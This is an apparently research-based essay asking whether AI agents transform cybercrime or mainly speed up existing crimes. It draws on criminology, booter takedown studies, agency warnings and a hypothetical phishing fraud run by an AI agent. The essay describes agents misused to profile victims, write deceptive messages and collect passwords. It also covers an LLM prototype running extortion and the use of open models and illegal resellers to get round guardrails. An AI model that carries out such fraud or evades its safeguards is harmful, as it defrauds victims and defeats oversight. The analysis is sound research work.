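# Whether AI agents transform cybercrime or mainly speed up existing crimes

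## Cybercrime, AI agents and the disagreement between researchers

Cybercrime is crime that makes significant use of digital technology, as the sociologist Jonathan Lusthaus defines it in *The Cybercrime Industry* (2025). Texting an accomplice is not significant enough to make a burglary a cybercrime. Criminologists usually divide cybercrime into two groups. Cyber-dependent crimes are impossible without computers, such as spreading malware (software that damages a machine, spies on it or takes control of it). Cyber-enabled crimes are older offences that computers make easier or larger, and fraud is the standard example. Someone who takes payment on an auction site for a camera that does not exist is doing what mail-order swindlers did, but can reach more customers.

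The line between the groups is not firm. Ransomware is malware that encrypts a victim's files until the victim pays. Collier and Hutchings point out in *Cybercrime* that the malware is cyber-dependent, while ransom is a traditional offence. Lusthaus goes further and calls the division "illusory", because technical offences nearly always serve a conventional one such as theft, extortion or espionage. Some 25 years ago, the criminologist Peter Grabosky argued that online crime was familiar crime in a new medium, while David Wall held that the internet had features too novel for the old categories. Much of the current argument about AI repeats theirs. The two labels are still useful in law because they show why legislatures had to write new statutes against unauthorised access to computers, but they are little help in understanding who commits a crime or why.

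Cybercrime figures also need careful interpretation. Collier and Hutchings write that the measured crime rate in England and Wales doubled overnight when the national crime survey began asking about fraud and computer misuse, which it did only in 2016. Crime had already been moving online for some time, so the increase came from the new questions rather than a doubling of crime that year.

### How the trade works

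In the 1980s, computer crime was mostly the work of a few skilled people who built their own tools. *Stand-Alone Complex or Vibercrime?* (Hughes, Collier and Thomas, 2026) describes how this changed. Newcomers in the 1990s started out with tools that others had written, often with little idea of how they worked. The tools were awkward to use, so a side business developed in helping buyers configure them. Sellers eventually found that they made more money by keeping the tools and selling the use of them, with help included. This led to cybercrime-as-a-service, the sale or rental of tools, access and labour for crime, which means buyers need little skill.

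Cybercriminals came to specialise. Some groups break into company networks and sell the access. Others write malware, run hosting firms that shelter criminal websites, or rent out botnets, which are networks of infected computers under one operator's control. Booter services sell denial-of-service attacks, which flood a website or home connection with traffic until it stops working. Launderers and money mules handle cash-out, which means turning stolen data or access into money that the offender can safely use. Mules are people whose bank accounts receive stolen money and pass it on. Lusthaus did fieldwork in twenty countries over seven years and interviewed almost 250 police officers, security professionals and former offenders. He describes an industry with managers, accounts and marketing, whose organisers in places such as Eastern Europe recruit from the same talent pool as technology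 companies. People with no technical ability also work in the industry, particularly in cash-out.

In *Cybercrime is (often) boring* (2021), Collier, Clayton and colleagues studied the daily work of people who run booter services. They held eleven interview sessions with people who administered the services, and searched a large archive of underground forums and chat channels for discussions of similar work. Operators spent most of the day on upkeep, which meant dealing with server outages, placating customers, reading abuse reports and working around the payment companies and hosts that kept shutting them out. One former operator called the business a "place where you learn nothing new". An earlier version of the study, *Crime is boring*, describes how the dull jobs pass to low-paid contractors.

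Most of these groups had never automated the routine work. They could buy the technology but lacked the skill to use it for administration. The tedium also pushed the trade towards a few large suppliers, since newcomers who did not want to run servers could resell somebody else's capacity. One operator said that 70% of the service's attack power came from other sites. The interviews cover only English-language booter services, a small part of cybercrime, but they are a useful baseline because they predate AI agents. They show that the industry lacked the kind of administrative help that office software companies now sell.

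### What an AI agent is

A language model is a program, trained on very large amounts of text, that generates text in response to text. The simplest way to use one is through a chatbot, where the user asks a question, the model generates an answer, and the user does everything else. Hughes and colleagues note that programmers first used ChatGPT this way, as a replacement for cheat sheets. Programmers asked a question, copied the code from the answer, pasted it into their own program and ran it.

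An AI agent is a language model that runs in a loop with tools, so that it plans and carries out a multi-step task with little human input. Hughes and colleagues explain how this works in coding agents. Developers fine-tune the model to write short commands in a fixed format alongside ordinary text, for instance to read or write a file. A surrounding program finds these commands, runs them and returns the results to the model, along with any relevant files. The model then writes its next command. If a command fails, the model also receives the error message and can adjust its next attempt.

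Criminals have long used scripts, a simpler kind of automation in which a person writes out every step in advance. A script is fast, costs almost nothing to run and does the same thing every time, but it breaks when the website it works on changes. Suppose a booter customer complains that the service is down. A script can restart the server whenever it stops responding, and a chatbot can tell the operator how to restart it. An agent with access to the right accounts could read the complaint, check the server, restart it, move to another host if that failed, and write an apology to the customer. The agent costs more per run and makes mistakes that a well-tested script does not, so a script may remain the better choice for a job that never varies, as Hughes and colleagues observe of pre-made scripts in general.

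AI agents could take over many parts of a crime. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, said in November 2026 that generative and agentic systems can speed up phishing, deepfakes (faked audio or video of real people) and multi-stage attacks, according to EconoTimes' *GAO Says AI Expands Cyberattack Reach While Aiding U.S. Defenders* (2026). Hughes and colleagues expect much of the gain to come from less dramatic tasks, such as translation, project management, finance and server administration.

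AI agents can also be used to break into computer systems. The journalist Alexander Martin (2026) reports in *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* that Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has observed more AI-assisted attacks since September. The attackers use agent software designed for red teams, specialists who test an organisation's systems by attacking them. According to the NCSC, this software works faster than human attackers, searches exhaustively, learns immediately from failure and costs little to run. It is also noisy and therefore easy to detect, but the NCSC doubts that this will last.

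### The steps of a crime

To say which parts of a crime an agent could do, one needs a list of the parts. Criminologists call such a list a crime script: the ordered steps an offender must complete, from preparation to spending the money. (The word has nothing to do with the computer scripts above. Derek Cornish, who introduced the idea to criminology in 1994, took it from psychologists, who used it for everyday routines such as ordering a meal in a restaurant.) A simple phishing fraud, in which a false message tricks people into giving up their bank passwords, runs roughly like this:

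1. Get a list of email addresses or phone numbers.
2. Build a copy of a bank's login page and find a host for it.
3. Write the message and send it.
4. Collect the passwords that victims type in.
5. Log in to the accounts and get past the bank's further checks.
6. Transfer the money to a money mule.
7. Have the mule withdraw it or pass it on, until the offender can spend it.

Other criminals already sell most of the early steps as services, so an offender with a little money does not need to know how to do them. An agent could do them more cheaply, write a better message in the victim's own language, and answer victims who reply. It is much less clear how an agent could help with the last two steps, which depend on bank accounts in real people's names, because banks look out for those accounts.

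Breaking the crime up in this way also shows why speeding up one step may change little. Suppose a crew collects 1,000 working passwords a month and has enough money mules to empty 50 accounts. If an AI agent raises the number of passwords to 2,000, the crew can pick richer victims but can still empty only 50 accounts.

### The two positions

One view is that AI agents transform cybercrime into a different kind of crime by removing the need for skill and staff.

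Criminal firms must pay coders, administrators, translators and customer-service workers, any of whom may quit, inform or get arrested. If one person with a set of agents can do all their jobs, the owner can run the firm alone, and people who could never have run such a firm can start one. Hughes and colleagues call the extreme case the Stand-Alone Complex, a "crime-gang-in-a-box" that an individual buys and leaves running. They offer it as a hypothetical, and compare the change it would bring to the rise of cybercrime-as-a-service. Warnings from security agencies give this view some support. According to The Straits Times' *AI cybersecurity risks* (2026), the Five Eyes, the intelligence alliance of the United States, Britain, Canada, Australia and New Zealand, warned in June that AI "lowers barriers for malicious actors". In December the NCSC published a post titled *A major step change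 in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026). But these warnings are about what attackers can do, and more capable attackers may still commit the same crimes in the same sort of gang.

The opposing view is that agents mainly speed up existing crimes, because most cybercrime already takes little skill. Offenders rent what they cannot build, and much of the work already runs on scripts, so agents lower a barrier that the trade in criminal services had largely removed. Factors other than skill hold these crimes back. *Combating Organized Platform Abuse* (2026) draws on research into spam and underground markets, which found that the means to start attacks are cheap and easy to multiply, while ways to turn them into money are scarce, face identity checks and grow slowly. *Silicon den*, by Anderson, Clayton and colleagues, likewise treats each cybercrime as a business with barriers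 to entry, limits on its growth and an eventual maximum size. Hughes and colleagues, after reading criminals' own forums, judge that AI has so far intensified the trade in criminal services without breaking it up. The NCSC likewise found that in the recent attacks "none of the weaknesses being exploited are new or novel". Its annual review, *The impact of AI on cyber threat* (2026), rates a fundamental change in attackers' goals as unlikely and a gain in their speed, scale and efficiency as highly likely.

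Both sides accept that agents make attacks cheaper and more numerous. They disagree about whether agents can also overcome whatever limits a given crime, and whether enough extra volume would amount to a change of kind. Remarks by Richard Horne, the NCSC's chief executive, show how easily these two questions can be treated as one. In *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief*, Martin (2026) quotes Horne as saying that the danger arises "not because AI has invented new ways to attack us", and then that attackers can now find and exploit old weaknesses on a scale "once unimaginable".

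### Why the answer matters

Police have benefited from the division of labour among cybercriminals. A raid on one large booter service also disables the smaller ones that resell its capacity, and a gang's staff may talk to police. If AI agents replace the staff and suppliers, both advantages shrink. But if criminals still need money mules and launderers, detectives have good reason to concentrate on them, however many phishing messages go out.

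For banks, the choice is whether to spend money on stopping false messages and stolen logins or on checking payments before they leave. The speed-up view supports spending on payment checks, because getting the money out is the step that limits criminals. But The Hacker News' *AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Trigger Unauthorized Payments at Indian Banks and Fintech Firms* (2026) reports a warning from CERT-In, India's national computer-emergency agency, that AI-assisted attackers have been abusing trusted business workflows to set off unauthorised payments at financial and technology firms. This complicates the case for payment checks, because attackers who can work inside a firm's own payment process may not need to beat its checks from outside.

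AI companies have to decide how much to spend on guardrails, the training and filters that make a model refuse or flag harmful requests. Hughes and colleagues found encouraging signs that guardrails hold criminals back. But the NCSC attributes the spread of attack agents largely to cheap, capable open models and to illegal resellers of access to commercial models. People can run open models on their own machines, where a company can't cut them off as it could by closing a customer's account.

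Whether AI agents transform cybercrime or mainly speed it up matters to lawmakers deciding which laws to write. The British government plans to consult on whether to make technology companies liable for breaches caused by their insecure products. Liability would help if agents mainly exploit familiar weaknesses faster, since fewer weaknesses would mean fewer crimes of every kind. It would do less against a new kind of offender, and legislators might then want to create new offences or impose duties on suppliers of agents.

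Deciding between the two views first requires a test for "transformation", because the agencies and the criminologists use the word differently. The test can then be applied to how crime moved when technology or security changed in the past, mainly in card fraud before and after chip cards and in the turn from online bank theft to ransomware. Those cases make it possible to look for the step that limits each crime, and so to predict where agents should make a difference. The evidence about agents themselves should come only after that. It covers criminals' forum posts, documented attacks and banned accounts, and whether any crime exists that could not exist without an agent. Comparing earlier forecasts with recorded losses gives a last check on how far to trust a prediction of either kind.

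## What would count as a transformation

Criminologists arguing over whether online crime was new relied largely on metaphors about wine. Grabosky's *Virtual Criminality: Old Wine in New Bottles?* (2001; Spanish translation by Miguel Cano Paños, *Criminalidad virtual*, 2019) held that online crime was "basically the same as the terrestrial crime with which we are familiar". The essay applies a standard explanation of crime, which requires a motive, an opportunity and the absence of a capable guardian, meaning anyone or anything able to prevent it. Grabosky sees nothing new in the motives of computer criminals, who act from greed, lust, revenge or a taste for adventure. Opportunities multiply as more people and businesses go online. Guardianship is the hardest part. If someone in Albania defrauded an investor in Australia, for example, police in both countries might have more pressing cases,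 and perhaps nobody would investigate. Grabosky concludes that users will have to be their own first line of defence.

So the best-known case for continuity already includes one large change, which is that police forces working within national borders can do much less about a familiar crime. The sociologist Wanda Capeller, on the other side of the debate, held that the internet creates new forms of crime and that criminology needs a new paradigm to deal with them, according to Norrie in *Dialogue and Debate*.

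### Taking the technology away

In *What are Cybercrimes?*, Wall proposes an "elimination test" that sorts offences by what would remain of them without the internet. Some would carry on much as before. A gang that looks up its victims online, for example, would go back to other sources. Others would continue with less reach, such as frauds that now find victims all over the world. The rest would disappear. Wall calls these "true" cybercrimes, and his usual example is spam. The sorting is useful because existing law and police experience already cover most offences that would survive, while the true cybercrimes may have no ready remedy.

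The result depends heavily on how one describes the offence. *What are Cybercrimes?* lists phishing among the true cybercrimes, but Wall (2007), in *Policing Cybercrimes*, gives only spam and online theft of intellectual property as examples. Either choice is defensible, because without the internet nobody can send a fake email from a bank, but a swindler can still trick someone into giving up their account details over the telephone. Collier and Hutchings make the same point about denial-of-service attacks, since protesters can block the entrance to a building and saboteurs can cut telephone lines. *Conclusions*, the closing chapter of a later book on digital harm, likewise warns that no field of crime straightforwardly passes or fails the test.

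Applying Wall's test to AI agents means removing the agent but keeping the scripts, rented services and hired help that criminals already had. By that comparison, showing that an agent can write a scam message is not enough, because criminals could already buy one. Most crimes that use agents would probably fall into Wall's middle group, where the offence would still happen without the agent but in smaller volume. His test doesn't settle whether a difference in volume amounts to a transformation.

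### Two decades of evidence

Drawing on far more research than Grabosky or Wall had, Lusthaus (2024) concluded in *Reconsidering Crime and Technology* that cybercrime is largely old crime in a new setting. Online criminal markets borrow old institutions to help strangers trust each other. CarderPlanet, a forum for card fraudsters that opened in 2001, vetted its sellers, held buyers' money until the goods arrived and gave its officers titles from the Sicilian Mafia. Offline ties matter too. Phishing crews in Amsterdam found their members and money mules through people they already knew. Nigerian email scams grew out of earlier scams by paper letter.

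Lusthaus also distinguishes a new law from a new kind of behaviour, which people often confuse. He compares computer crime laws with the American racketeering statute of 1970, which gave prosecutors a better way to pursue the Mafia without changing what the Mafia was. He accepts that technology can change crime. Cars changed bank robbery, for example, and the police responded by setting up mobile units.

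Lusthaus's review is good evidence that cybercriminals cooperate much as other criminals do, but weaker evidence that nothing important changed. He describes how cybercrime turned, around 2001, from a loose pastime driven by fun or mischief into an industry run for profit, even though the thefts themselves were not new. Because the review concerns financially motivated crime by people, it cannot rule out that software acting with little supervision would behave differently.

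### The Stand-Alone Complex and Vibercrime

Hughes and colleagues set out two hypothetical scenarios for how AI might affect the trade, one with the most disruption they think plausible and one with the least.

In the Stand-Alone Complex, the automated gang with a single owner, work, tools, culture and business models would all change together. People would still be needed to make repairs, because the tools would be unreliable and police and technology companies would keep breaking them. Operators would also fight over things that agents can't make, such as infected machines and hosting companies willing to shelter them.

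In Vibercrime, criminals adopt AI piecemeal, and the economic structure of cybercrime stays largely the same. The name plays on "vibe coding", which means describing a program to a model in ordinary language and paying little attention to the code it writes. Skilled programmers gain a little speed, lose some of it checking the output, and perhaps manage more projects at once. Novices flood the market with shoddy products they don't understand and can't maintain.

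The scenarios partly overlap. Hughes and colleagues also expect Vibercrime to bring "a drastic reduction in the number of staff" that a criminal business needs, which is hard to reconcile with an unchanged organisation. They expect both scenarios to restore the lone hacker to prominence, so a rise in one-person operations would not show which scenario had arrived. A better sign would be whether lone operators still depend on a market of suppliers. The existing structure has survived if they still rent attack capacity, buy stolen passwords and pay money mules, but not if agents do this work and the suppliers lose their customers.

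The lone operator is also an old idea. In *Policing Cybercrimes*, Wall expected the internet to empower a "single agent", meaning one person, to control a whole complex crime cheaply and with few accomplices who might talk. Instead, cybercriminals mostly specialized and worked together. CarderPlanet's leader told a Russian magazine that there were no "universal" carders, and that criminals with different skills had to cooperate.

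### Four questions

The following list combines these writers' separate tests so that readers can ask the same questions of any claim about AI agents. None of the writers proposes the list itself.

1. **Is the harmful act new?** The law offers a way to check. Brenner, a legal scholar, asked in 2001 whether cybercrimes differ from other crimes in ways that call for new law. Her later post, CircleID's *Crime vs. Cybercrime* (2005), starts from the three elements of a crime in the Anglo-American tradition: conduct, intent and harm. If all three match an older offence, the act is not new.
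2. **Is the organisation new?** This covers who does the work, who supplies whom and who takes the profit. A gang that replaces its translator with software has cut a cost. A trade that no longer needs specialist suppliers has changed its organisation.
3. **Are the offenders or the victims different?** Agents might let people offend who could not have done so before, or make it worth robbing people whom criminals used to ignore.
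4. **Do existing defences and laws still work?** Criminals get past particular filters all the time, and the makers update them. The serious case is one where updating the same kind of defence no longer helps, or where the police cannot use the laws they have.

A change under any of the first three headings is a transformation in that respect, and one can occur without the others. The fourth question is about consequences. A failing defence does not by itself make the crime a different one, but it is what banks and police most need to know about.

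The third question has a more radical version, in which the agent itself is the offender. Campedelli (2025), in *A Criminology of Machines*, reports a division of AI crime into crimes with AI, crimes against AI and crimes by AI. His example of the last is a program that bought illegal goods online. He argues that criminologists should stop treating agents only as tools, and he asks whether theories written for humans will explain how agents interact. He adds that not all deviance is crime; for example, two agents that together distort prices in an online market may break no law.

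### A phishing fraud run by an agent

Suppose one person gives an agent a list of companies and a budget. The agent finds the names of employees, writes each a message that mentions their work, answers those who reply, collects their passwords and logs in. It then sends money to the accounts of money mules the person has hired.

Using an AI agent to deceive a victim and take money is not a new kind of crime, because the conduct, intent and loss are those of ordinary fraud. The same offence can be committed without an agent. *Engineered Persuasion* (2026) cites a count by the Anti-Phishing Working Group, an industry body, of 1,003,924 phishing attacks in the first quarter of 2025. The owner still has criminal intent if the agent chooses a victim or a lie that the owner never thought of, because the owner set out to defraud strangers and left the details to the agent, as gang leaders have long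 left them to subordinates.

The organisation has partly changed. Targeted phishing used to require slow research on each victim, and agents can now do much of it. A survey, *LLM agents security duality* (2026), describes an experimental system of several agents that collected email addresses with 95.9% accuracy and phone numbers with 71.4%. The person in our example may no longer need a researcher, a writer or a translator, but still needs hosting and mules. This is much closer to Vibercrime than to the Stand-Alone Complex. The answer would change if the agent could also recruit and manage the mules, or get the money out without them.

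It is hard to say whether the victims are different. When tailoring a message took hours, it made sense only for targets with access to a lot of money, and everyone else received crude spam. If tailoring takes almost no effort, a school secretary may receive the kind of message that once went to a finance director. She was already a target, though, so the change is in the quality of the fraud. It is also unclear how much better the messages will be. *Engineered Persuasion* stresses that a cheap message is not necessarily a convincing one. The study tested which workplace details made AI-written messages more believable, but participants knew the messages were simulated, so the results cannot show how many people would have been fooled at work.

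Among existing defences, fraud law applies without amendment, though the agent's owner may still be in another country, a problem Grabosky raised in 2001. Filters do worse because they catch mass phishing partly by recognising repeated text, and Hughes and colleagues point out that AI-written messages vary far more. A bank's check on a large payment to an unfamiliar account should remain more effective, because it does not depend on how convincing the message was.

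Phishing by agent is therefore an old offence that now needs fewer people, may reach a wider range of well-targeted victims, and weakens one line of defence. On these answers, it is mostly a faster version of an existing crime. A reader who cares most about the third question could reasonably want evidence of who loses the money before agreeing.

### When cheaper becomes different

Some will object that this list unfairly leaves out cost, which agents change most. They argue that if the cost of a crime falls far enough, it becomes a different crime.

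There is a serious case that committing old crimes more cheaply and on a much larger scale counts as a transformation. The legal scholar Bert-Jaap Koops lists automation, massive scale and negligible losses that add up among the features that make cybercrime distinctive. *Ransomware 3.0* (2025) describes a prototype in which a language model runs an extortion attack from start to finish for about $0.70, and calls this a "fundamental economic shift" because smaller victims become profitable. Committing many small crimes can also help criminals avoid the police without any new technique. According to Computing's *'Silent stealing'*, a report by the Royal United Services Institute, a British think tank, observes that a thief can go for £10 million from a bank or steal £10 a hundred thousand times. The small thefts bring in only £1 million, but they are likely to go unnoticed because hardly anyone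 reports losing £10.

One argument against counting higher volume alone as a transformation is that it leaves the offence, the law and the remedy unchanged. If the number of phishing messages doubles, the same statute covers them and the same payment check stops the money. Email cut the cost of sending a fraudulent letter from a postage stamp to almost nothing. Advance-fee fraud, in which the victim pays up front for a fortune that never comes, then reached many more people but remained the same crime. Alice Hutchings, a criminologist at Cambridge, told a UK Parliament committee that the landscape "has not changed that much", since most online fraud still consists of very many very small losses. The evidence she cited compares estimates from 2012 with later ones, so it covers the period before AI agents.

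I think the reply wins as far as the definition goes, but it concedes more than its supporters may like.

Lower costs count as a transformation when they change the answer to one of the four questions. If attackers start extorting small firms they previously ignored, the answer to the third question changes because the victims are different. The £10 thefts are similar, because they move the loss from one bank that would call the police to a hundred thousand people who won't. When bank robbers began using cars, the offence stayed the same, but officers on foot could no longer catch them and police forces had to reorganise. In each case, we can identify what the extra speed or volume changed. The claim that costs have fallen "enough" can't be tested on its own, because it sets no threshold.

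How far costs do fall, and for which crimes, depends on what limits each crime in the first place.

### Different tests, different verdicts

Much of the disagreement about AI and cybercrime comes from writers answering different questions. Adkins, Evron and Schneier (2025) write in *Autonomous AI Hacking and the Future of Cybersecurity* that agents hack "at computer speeds and scale" and that this will "change everything". Hughes and colleagues call the adoption of AI by criminals "non-transformative to date". The first statement, like the security agencies' warnings, concerns what attacks can do, while the second concerns how criminals run their businesses. Grabosky would see an old crime because he would judge by the motive and the act. Campedelli would see something criminology has not yet described, because he would consider who is acting.

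Strong claims of transformation are sometimes partly exaggerated. Schneier on Security's *Why AIs Will Become Hackers* (2022) reports a talk in which the security technologist Bruce Schneier said that AI hacking would be a difference "in kind" and not just in degree, then admitted that this was "a bit of hyperbole". He was also talking about AI that finds loopholes in human systems of rules, a much wider subject than computer crime.

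Other disagreements remain even when terms are carefully defined. In *Cybersecurity and the Gap Between Skill and Ability* (2026), Schneier argues that AI gives people the ability to attack without the skill, which adds new attackers, many of them outsiders not restrained by professional norms. Hughes and colleagues studied criminals' forums and found that novices got little from AI coding tools compared with the ready-made scripts they already had. Both sides are answering the third question, but they expect different people to commit the crimes.

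## How opportunity and displacement predict where crime moves

Whether AI agents bring in new offenders or mostly help existing ones depends on why people commit crimes and why they stop. Criminologists have studied both questions by observing how crime changes when circumstances do, such as when families leave their homes empty all day or police shut down a website. Nearly all of this research concerns changes that made crime harder, while agents make it easier, so the findings do not apply directly.

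### Offender, target and guardian

Grabosky borrowed his explanation of online crime from routine activity theory, which the American sociologists Lawrence Cohen and Marcus Felson introduced in 1979. In their version, a crime requires a motivated offender to meet a suitable target while no capable guardian is present. The guardian is usually an ordinary person, such as a neighbour or a shop assistant.

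Cohen and Felson wanted to explain why the reported rate of robbery in the United States rose by 263% between 1960 and 1975, and burglary by 200%, while many of the conditions that people blamed for crime were improving. They argued that changes in daily life had created more opportunities for crime. More married women went out to work and more people lived alone, so the share of homes where a census interviewer found nobody in at 8 a.m. rose by almost half between 1960 and 1971. Goods also became easier to carry. The lightest television in the Sears catalogue weighed 38 pounds in 1960 and 15 pounds in 1970. Burglary shifted towards these opportunities, with daytime break-ins at homes growing from 16% to 33% of burglaries while the commercial share fell from 60% to 36%.

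The shift from shops to homes is better evidence than the overall rise, since many other things rose in those years and could have pushed crime up. It also shows how crime can move without any change in the criminals. Cohen and Felson took the inclination to offend as given and asked only what opportunities people with that inclination would encounter.

Yar (2005), in *The Novelty of ‘Cybercrime’*, asked how much of this theory applies online. A bank login is a suitable target, and a system administrator can be a guardian. But the theory depends on offender and target being in the same place at the same time, which is why it can predict that burglars will prefer an empty street at eleven in the morning. Online, every target is about equally close to every offender at any hour, and one person can reach thousands of others at once. Yar concluded that the core concepts largely carry over, but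 that these differences give qualified support to the view that cybercrime is a distinctive form of crime.

Later tests support his caution. Leukfeldt and Yar (2016), in *Applying routine activity theory to cybercrime*, used a sample of 9,161 people to see what predicted becoming a victim. Being visible online clearly mattered, but the target's value and technical protection had almost no effect. *A Systematic Literature Review of Routine Activity Theory's Applicability* also describes conflicting findings among studies of this kind. Value may have had little effect because much cybercrime is untargeted, and a bulk phishing email reaches rich and poor alike. If agents make it easy to identify lucrative targets, wealth should start to predict who becomes a victim in surveys like Leukfeldt and Yar's.

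### Why offenders switch, or give up

A common objection to crime prevention is that it only moves crime around. On this view, a burglar stopped by a better lock will break in next door instead. Cornish and Clarke (1987), in *Understanding Crime Displacement*, answered this objection with a rational choice account, in which offenders weigh what a particular crime offers against what it demands, though not necessarily carefully or with good information.

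Cornish and Clarke argue that each kind of crime has "choice-structuring properties", the mix of opportunities, costs and benefits that attracts some people and puts off others. For thefts that yield cash, these include the likely takings, the skill and planning needed, whether the thief needs accomplices, whether the thief must face the victim, and whether there are stolen goods to sell. Someone who steals wallets from a gym's changing rooms might try a swimming pool if the gym installs lockers. The same person is unlikely to start robbing post offices, which takes nerve and perhaps a partner, and carries a long prison sentence. Offenders switch when another crime has similar properties, and otherwise many give up or commit fewer crimes.

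Hesseling's *Displacement* (1994), a review of earlier research, likewise concludes that offenders are most likely to switch to familiar targets or to crimes that make similar demands. *The Evidence on Displacement*, a guide for police from the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing, adds that career criminals and people stealing for money are more likely to look for alternatives, while casual offenders are more likely to stop. A casual shoplifter would be unlikely to travel to a distant supermarket because the local one had improved its security.

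Most profit-driven cybercriminals tend to move to another target when blocked, because crime is often their job and the next target is no harder to reach than the last.

### How often crime moves

Displacement can move crime to another place, time, target, method, offence or offender. Its opposite is diffusion of benefits, in which crime also falls among unprotected targets. If police patrol one street, for example, burglars may avoid the next street too because they do not know where the patrols end.

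Guerette and Bowers (2009), in *Assessing the Extent of Crime Displacement and Diffusion of Benefits*, reviewed 102 evaluations of projects that tried to prevent crime by changing the situation in which it occurred. Because many evaluations looked for several kinds of movement, the review covered more than 570 observations. Displacement appeared in 26% of them and diffusion of benefits in 27%. The table gives the figures for five forms of displacement, with online examples added, and leaves out the sixth, in which a new offender replaces one who has stopped or been arrested.

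| What changes | Online example | Observations | Displacement found | Diffusion found |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Place | A phishing site moves to a host that ignores complaints | 272 | 23% | 37% |
| Offence | A card thief turns to extortion | 140 | 26% | 16% |
| Target | Ticket fraudsters turn to small travel agencies | 80 | 33% | 24% |
| Method | A booter service switches from PayPal to Bitcoin | 49 | 22% | 12% |
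| Time | Fraudsters book flights just before departure | 31 | 36% | 16% |

Displacement was no more common than its opposite, diffusion, across all the observations in this review, but only because almost half of them concern place, where diffusion is common. In the other four rows combined, displacement appeared in 84 of 300 observations and diffusion in 52. Place matters least online, so the overall tie is probably too optimistic for cybercrime. Even so, displacement was absent from more than two-thirds of those 300 observations.

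According to the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing's *Appendix A*, these figures are a general guide, based on two reviewers' records of whether each evaluation contained evidence "consistent with" displacement or diffusion. The percentages show how often displacement occurred, not how much crime moved. In a subset of 13 studies, when crime did shift to nearby places, the shift was usually smaller than the reduction the project had achieved.

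In one case from the police guide, new identity checks in Sweden greatly reduced cheque fraud, and researchers found no sign that offenders had moved to the other crimes they examined. In another, tighter security reduced robberies at cash machines in New York and Los Angeles in the early 1990s without an increase in bank robbery. But the guide also warns that offenders may move to crimes that are hard to detect, such as internet fraud. Police records will not show displaced cheque fraud if the fraudsters have gone online and nobody reports the losses.

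### What happened when police closed booter services

Booter services, which sell denial-of-service attacks, offer a better test, because researchers can count the attacks directly.

Collier, Thomas and colleagues (2019), in *Booting the Booters*, used records from decoy servers that booters had mistaken for machines they could bounce traffic off. They had no control group, since a police operation against booters affects the whole market. Instead, they modelled how many attacks to expect each week from June 2016 to April 2019, given the upward trend, the month and the date of Easter (attacks rise in school holidays). They then looked for periods when the real number fell well below the model:

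log(expected attacks) = baseline + trend + month + Easter + effect of intervention

An estimated effect of −0.393, for example, means that attacks fell to e^−0.393, or about 68%, of the expected number. Attacks fell by this amount, 32%, after the FBI seized 15 booter domains and announced three arrests in December 2018, and they stayed down for ten weeks. The takedown of a single large service, Webstresser, in April 2018 cut attacks by 21% for three weeks, but attacks on the Netherlands more than doubled, apparently as revenge on the Dutch police who had led the operation.

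In October 2016, the forum HackForums removed its section for booter advertising, and attacks fell by 30% for 13 weeks. This was one of the longest effects, even though the removal closed no booters. Buyers could still have bought attacks, but they had lost the easiest place to find a seller. Small obstacles seem to have put off many customers. When PayPal closed booters' accounts, only 11% of one large service's PayPal customers switched to Bitcoin.

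Collier and colleagues found the dips first and then matched them to events, so in a period crowded with arrests and sentencings, some matches could be coincidence. Differences between countries make coincidence less likely. The Webstresser arrests had clear effects in the United States and much of Europe but no statistically significant effect in Russia, where users had less to fear from foreign police.

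Police tried again on a larger scale in December 2022, when they seized 49 domains belonging to the biggest booters, and took another 13 the following May. Vu, Kristoff and colleagues (2025), in *Assessing the Aftermath*, worked with the police and hosted the warning page shown on the seized sites, so they could count the people who kept visiting. More than half of the sites seized in the first wave came back, typically within a day, and every site from the second wave came back, typically within two days. But the returning sites had 80–90% less traffic than before. The first wave cut attacks worldwide by 20–40%, the second did very little, and the overall effect lasted about six weeks at most.

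The operators therefore recovered almost at once, while their customers took weeks to return. An AI agent that could rebuild a website in minutes would typically save an operator only a day or two, and it would not bring the customers back.

Britain's National Crime Agency also targeted customers by setting up fake booters that took registrations and then told users they had been dealing with the police. Vu and colleagues found in forum and chat discussions that the operations had changed how safe users felt and led some operators to leave the market. This is a plausible route for diffusion online, because a customer who has met one fake booter has reason to distrust the real ones. An earlier campaign of search advertisements warned young people in Britain that attacks were illegal. It coincided with a halt in the growth of attacks on British targets, while attacks on American targets kept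 rising. Growth resumed about two months after the advertisements stopped.

Dark web markets, hidden sites that sell drugs and stolen data, provide similar but more limited evidence. After police closed AlphaBay in 2017, many users moved to a rival market, Hansa, not knowing that Dutch police were already monitoring its server. David Décary-Hétu and Luca Giommoni examined Operation Onymous, which closed many markets at once in November 2014, and judged its effect limited in time and scope. Many dealers retired soon afterwards, but prices did not rise, which suggests that others quickly replaced them.

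### Arms races and crime harvests

Displacement describes a single move by offenders, but defenders then respond and offenders move again. The British criminologist Paul Ekblom has compared this cycle to a biological arms race, in which predators and prey keep adapting to each other. On this view, no defence works permanently, and a good defence is one its makers can renew faster than offenders learn to beat it.

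Companies often release useful products without much thought about how thieves could exploit them, and thieves do so until the losses force a fix. Criminologists call this interval a crime harvest. In Leukfeldt and Holt's *The Human Factor of Cybercrime* (2020), the criminologist Benoît Dupont draws on a similar theory by Martin Killias, in which new technology opens a breach, offenders exploit it, and technical and legal fixes close it once the damage threatens an industry. Dupont thinks that cybercriminals' agility gives them a real but short-lived advantage, and that the cycle runs much faster online than in nature.

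Airline ticket fraud, which Alice Hutchings, Sergio Pastrana and Richard Clayton describe in the same book, went through several rounds of such a race. Fraudsters used to buy tickets with stolen card details. As airlines got better at spotting these purchases, fraudsters stole loyalty points or tricked travel agents into revealing the passwords to their booking systems. They booked close to departure to leave less time for checks. This meant buying one-way flights, and once those became a warning sign, fraudsters added return flights that nobody intended to take. Some advised each other to use small travel agencies, which could not afford good fraud detection, and a few small family firms went out of business as a result.

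Large companies did fairly well in this race, partly because they could see how all their customers behaved, while fraudsters had to guess what normal behaviour looked like. Smaller firms bore much of the cost. If agents speed up the race, the gap will probably widen between firms that can afford to keep updating their defences and those that cannot. Agents may also produce a new crime harvest, as companies give them access to email and payments before anyone knows how thieves will abuse it.

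### When crime gets easier

An agent does not block a target. It reduces the effort that a crime takes, often for many targets at once. Nobody in this literature has tested a change of that kind with the care that went into the booter studies, but the rational choice account suggests what to expect. Put crudely, an offender goes ahead when

p × G > w × E + R

where p is the chance that an attempt succeeds, G the gain if it does, E the hours it takes, w what an hour of the offender's time is worth, and R the expected cost of getting caught. An agent mainly reduces E.

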